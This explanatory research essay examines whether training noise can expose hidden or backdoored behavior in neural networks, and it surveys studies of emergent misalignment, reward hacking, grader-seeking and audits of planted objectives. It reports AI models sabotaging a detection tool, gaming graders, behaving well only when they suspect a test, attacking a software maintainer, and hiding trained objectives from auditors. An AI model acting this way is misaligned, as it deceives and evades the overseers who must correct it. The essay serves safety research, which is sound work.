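Suppose a network has a million weights and 50,000 training examples. The examples' gradients span at most 50,000 dimensions, so at least 95% of the dimensions receive no noise at any step. With squared error, each example's gradient is also proportional to the error on that example, so a network that fits every example exactly receives no noise in any direction. Smoothed analysis instead adds noise to every weight, however well the network fits.

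Gradient noise also doesn't have to be Gaussian. Suppose only one example in 10,000 affects a certain weight, and always by the same amount. With batches of 100, about 99% of steps don't change the weight, and the rest change it by about ten standard deviations. Gaussian noise would produce a change that large about once in 10^23 steps. Each of these rare changes also moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the rare example, so it isn't noise in the sense that smoothed analysis requires.

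### Units that training never reaches

The mismatch is clearest for a ReLU unit that is inactive on every training example. Such a unit adds a·max(0, w·x + b) to the network's output f(x). Let s be 1 if the unit is active on the input x and 0 if it isn't, and let ℓ′ be the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output. The gradients for the unit's weights are

- ℓ′·a·s·x for the direction w,
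- ℓ′·a·s for the bias b,
- ℓ′·max(0, w·x + b) for the output weight a.

If the unit is inactive on x, all three are zero. If it is inactive on every training example, they are zero for every batch, so SGD's random choice of batches adds no noise to the unit's gradients.

Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm fails to recover a unit with a bias of −6. If a unit starts training with that bias, a million Gaussian examples will almost certainly never activate it, and plain SGD will then leave it unchanged. In deeper layers, an inactive unit can become active, because training may change the earlier units that supply its inputs.

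Weight decay, a common addition to SGD, does change silent units because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If it shrinks a weight by one part in 10,000 per step, 37% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Shrinking w and b by the same factor never changes the sign of w·x + b, so the unit stays silent on the training data while its effect on a trigger fades. Weight decay thus erodes unused mechanisms without adding randomness.

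The risk from a silent unit depends on how it got its weights. If it was never active, its weights are still random, apart from weight decay, and a trigger that activates it adds an arbitrary amount to the output. That could cause an error, but even many untrained units together are very unlikely to form a complicated plan by chance. A unit shaped by an earlier stage of training is more worrying. If pretraining taught a model some behavior and later training examples never activate the units responsible, those examples neither correct the behavior nor add noise to it. The same holds for a unit that an attacker wrote into the weights between two stages of training.

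### Transformers

The units in today's language models, which are transformers, are rarely silent in this strict sense. Many use smooth alternatives to ReLU, which have a small slope where ReLU's slope is zero. GELU, a common choice, has a slope of about −4 × 10^(−8) at an input of −6, so the unit receives a tiny gradient. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients, which can turn small gradients into much larger steps.

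Some parts of a transformer can still get exactly zero gradient from the training examples. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, and if it uses this list only for reading input, the list for a token that never occurs in training doesn't change. Some transformers also route each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and an expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient.

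For all other parts, we need a measure of how much training on one input affects another. If SGD takes a small step of size η on an example x, the output on a trigger x* changes by approximately

−η·ℓ′·(∇f(x)·∇f(x*)),

where ∇f(x) lists how much each weight affects the output on x. A silent unit contributes nothing to this dot product. In a transformer, the same weights serve many purposes, so the product is rarely zero, and training on ordinary text can disturb a hidden behavior. Ordinary examples correct changes that make ordinary outputs worse, but they don't necessarily correct changes in the output on a trigger.

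Transformers thus come closer to the assumption of smoothed analysis than one would expect from the silent ReLU unit. But the noise that reaches a trigger mechanism is a by-product of training on ordinary text, and it is strongest where the mechanism shares weights with ordinary abilities. The theorems require a minimum amount of independent noise in every weight, and nothing guarantees that. An attacker, or training itself, could also place the mechanism where it shares few weights with ordinary abilities.

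### What the random bits can reach

Besides the initial weights and the order of the data, reinforcement learning has a third source of chance, the model's own sampled outputs.

The initial weights are the closest match to the noise in smoothed analysis, because the developer usually draws every weight independently at random. But training happens after this draw, so gradient descent can overwrite the randomness in any part of the network that the training examples affect. The randomness survives mainly in unused parts of the network and in which of several equally well-fitting solutions training finds. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model lack even this variation, unless the developer adds new layers with random weights.

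The order of the training data can affect only mechanisms that some of the examples activate. It can matter for a mechanism learned from a few rare examples, for instance, because the effects of examples seen late in training have less time to fade.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers from its own probability distribution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. This random sampling can expose a hidden behavior to the training process only if the model sometimes shows that behavior during training. A deceptive model that can tell training from real use could make the behavior extremely unlikely during training, so it would partly control the randomness that is supposed to expose it.

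These sources of chance affect different parts of the same hidden behavior. For example, the customer-service model discloses account data when a message contains an odd string. Ordinary requests constantly require it to look up and write out account data, so training keeps adjusting the weights that do this. The part that recognizes the string may never be active in training. If so, noise in the data order would change how well the model handles accounts but leave the trigger almost unchanged.

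## How misbehavior has arisen in trained models

Randomness in training helps a detector only if the misbehavior depends on that randomness. If misbehavior is an accident of one training run, a second run should produce different misbehavior or none, and there is no reason to expect further training to make the original misbehavior steadily worse. Misbehavior that training selects should instead be similar across runs and become more common for as long as it is rewarded. Most of the misaligned behavior that researchers have traced to a cause appears to be selected, or to be a regular side effect of something selected, while ordinary mistakes look more like accidents.

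### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone doesn't explain it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

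In another version, the training answers contained insecure code only when a particular string appeared in the prompt. The trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the string was present, but did so in fewer than 0.1% of cases when it was absent. Betley and colleagues chose the trigger and the insecure code but not the misaligned answers to other questions, so an auditor who knew exactly what the training data contained could still have underestimated the trigger's effect.

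The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Good behavior can spread in the same way. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that training models on beneficial traits also improved their behavior in areas the training didn't cover.

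Separate fine-tuning runs also produce similar changes inside the model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had become misaligned but still gave some aligned answers. They subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones to get a "misalignment direction". Removing this direction from the activations of other misaligned versions, including some trained on different data, largely removed their misaligned behavior too. If each run had become misaligned in its own way, removing a direction found in one would have had little effect on the others.

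A follow-up by the same group, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggests why the runs converge. To train a model to give bad advice in only one area, the researchers had to penalize it for changing its answers elsewhere. The broadly misaligned solution fit the training data better than this narrow one for a change of the same size, and its performance held up better under noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted toward the broad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss.

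Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Much of the outcome appears to come from the pretrained model, which all of these runs share. This makes comparing runs less useful, but it helps detectors that inspect activations, because they can look for one known direction instead of an unlimited number of possible ones. However, that direction comes from models that misbehave openly, and a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger may show nothing unusual in that direction on ordinary inputs.

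### From reward hacking to sabotage

In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately chose bad training data. Reinforcement learning can produce similar misbehavior without such data. In reward hacking, developers reward a model for passing tests, and the model finds ways to pass them without doing the task.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing some reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training that were vulnerable to those hacks. The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it became more misaligned on every test they used. When they asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time, although nothing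 in training had rewarded sabotage.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, in which people's preferences between chat answers determine the reward. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. No attacker had planted a trigger, yet the model's misbehavior depended on the type of situation and was roughly limited to types the safety training hadn't covered. Making the safety training more varied reduced the problem.

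Another remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in these tasks. It hacked just as often, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security class, the effects of training on a behavior depend on what the context implies about it.

The researchers partly staged the setting by supplying knowledge of the hacks and selecting tasks they knew to be vulnerable. This affects how likely the outcome is in ordinary development, but it doesn't change the order of events, since misalignment appeared once the model began to be rewarded for hacking.

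### Models that side with the grader

A model can also behave well because it expects someone to check. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking with two examples. An AI steering a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by going around in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of a reward. A coding model that considers faking a test result but refrains only because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Its output is exactly what the developers wanted, so reading the output won't reveal the problem.

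Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency by changing what models believe about their graders. They fine-tuned the models on invented news articles, textbooks and papers written as if a claim about the graders were true. Stating the claim in the prompt is unreliable because a model may suspect a test.

1. They made two copies of a model.
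2. The first copy read documents implying that graders reward some feature f, such as a certain way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite.
3. The second copy read documents implying the reverse.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each used f.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate of using f minus the second copy's. If the first used f in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points. The conflict between the two authorities matters because a model might use f more often just from having read a lot about it.

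The researchers applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gaps stayed small in documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as the user and the developer. So the run made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then faced a task that required the tool. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded had far more influence on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same result.

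Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models with known tendencies. The gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 for the original. They also trained models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was for the authority it had been trained to please.

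The o3 results come from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the trend on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker, and we don't know which features of the o3 run mattered.

A reward-seeker misbehaves when it believes that nobody is grading, or that the grader wants something bad. This trigger is among the hardest to find by testing, since every test involves a grader. Further training may not help either. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing misbehavior may correct only the model's beliefs about what earns reward and leave its motives unchanged.

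### How a trait spreads in reinforcement learning

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) treats how misbehavior arises as a question of selection. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

A simple equation from separate work shows how such pressures operate. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training changes the log-weight θ of a behavior by

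Δθ = κη·π·Ā,

where π is the share of answers that show the behavior, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose there are only two ways to behave, and one earns g standard deviations more than the other. The average advantages are then (1 − π)g for the better one and −πg for the worse one. Subtracting one change in log-weight from the other shows that the log-odds of the better behavior rise in each batch by

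2κη·g·π(1 − π).

Biologists use an equation of this type, the replicator equation, to describe how an advantageous gene spreads. A behavior's growth depends on both its reward and how common it already is. Its log-odds rise 250,000 times as fast when its probability π is 1/2 as when π is one in a million. If groups contain 16 answers, a behavior that rare appears in about one group in 62,500, and training cannot reward or punish it in the others.

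A useful behavior that starts out rare may stay rare for most of training and then spread quickly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect. The effect makes the model's state before reinforcement learning important but not decisive. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which draws on 318 training runs, found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its final frequency, and that also accounting for how much reward the behavior earned improved the predictions.

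Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The Beam equation suggests why. If training covers 100 environments instead of one, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in only a hundredth of the batches, while a strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all of them. If both have the same advantage, the general strategy at first gains as much log-weight as the trick even if it is 100 times rarer.

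An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, produced the same pattern. Enough variety in training eventually made reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against training variety, the boundary between where reward-seeking became dominant and where it didn't was nearly a straight line.

One remedy for reward hacking is to make safety training more varied. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the model then misbehaved in fewer kinds of situations. But if graders can be fooled or models can learn to recognize them, variety may also favor a model that works out what each grader rewards. Whether training favors good conduct or reward-seeking depends on which earns more reward across all the tasks, and the two earn the same wherever grading is perfect.

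The equation also shows that selection can't act directly on a behavior that never appears in training, because its π is 0. Training can still strengthen the reasoning that would produce the behavior elsewhere, if the same reasoning earns reward now. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that simple reward-seeking is more likely than scheming, because a schemer needs the additional step of checking whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses that step in training, the step may fade, as unused weights do under weight decay. But a schemer that runs the check on every task would keep using it, so the argument applies only to parts of the plan that go unused during training.

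When nothing outside the model determines what earns reward, training can go in almost any direction. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model grade its own answers and ran the training with 60 seeds. The runs used the same starting model and prompts but produced different personas, including one loyal to the Party and one that claimed to love the universe. Developers' graders are much more consistent than this self-grading, and a consistent flaw in them pushes every run the same way.

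### Systematic and incoherent errors

The best evidence for accident comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent goal. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging over attempts, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1.

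In every test, including science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, errors became more incoherent the longer the model reasoned or acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimization algorithm. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the larger networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

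Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. A critique on LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), argues that the paper's emphasis on growing incoherence is selective, because larger models were more coherent in most of its experiments.

The measure rates rare failures as almost entirely incoherent, whatever their cause. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly with probability q, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). They add up to 1 − q, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is q. A model that gets the question right 99.9% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 99.9%, even if its failures are deliberate sabotage of one attempt in 1,000, chosen at random.

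Incoherence also doesn't measure how failures are distributed across inputs. If a model misbehaves every time a trigger appears, its error on that input is purely systematic, but a benchmark without the trigger would measure only the model's ordinary mistakes. When a failure varies between attempts at the same task, an auditor can expose it by repeating the task, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence. Repetition doesn't help with errors that a model makes every time, many of which are shared by different models.

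### Behavior that depends on being tested

Models can tell tests from real use fairly well, but this matters for detection only if it changes their behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the model's reasoning also more often mentioned that it was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they edited it to weaken the belief. Part of the improvement therefore depended on the model's belief that it was in a test, although training reduced covert actions even when the model didn't mention being tested.

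The UK AISI's October 2026 report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* shows how this makes a good result hard to interpret. In a cybersecurity test that July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

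Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. We can't tell from the attack rate alone whether they have better values or behave better when they recognize a test. Mythos 5, by contrast, may not have believed that the person was real, in which case the replays overstate how often it would knowingly attack someone.

Graders affect behavior during training as well. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This awareness isn't misbehavior, but a trigger for misbehavior could depend on it. If a model behaves differently when it detects a grader, its failures are not independent of whether it is being tested.

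### Audits of planted behavior

Researchers test how well auditors detect hidden behavior by training a model to have it and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases of the systems that grade AI models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned about the biases from invented documents and was then rewarded in training for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to admit its objective.

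Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within three days. Their methods included searching the data, analyzing the model's internal features and trying prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

A single AI agent auditing the same model did worse. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic report that it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

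*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The most effective tools used other AI models to generate varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well alone helped little when an AI agent had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

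Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The same behavior was easier to detect in models that had learned it from invented documents than in models that had learned it from example conversations. Stronger training against confessing made detection harder still.

Some planted behaviors are probably easier to find than unplanned ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on random, unrelated text. The difference in activations over the first few words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and amplifying it made the model produce text resembling the fine-tuning data. But mixing ordinary text into that data largely removed the traces. A behavior that develops gradually in a long and varied training run would probably leave fewer traces,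 and there may be no clean original to compare the model with. Participants in an auditing exercise also have the advantage of knowing that there is something to find.

Planted behaviors are harder to detect in other ways. Researchers train many of these models to deny what they do, whereas a model with an accidental flaw has had no such training. Unplanned misbehavior may even appear in a model's written reasoning. During one evaluation, Højmark and colleagues asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should please the grader, and answered 4.
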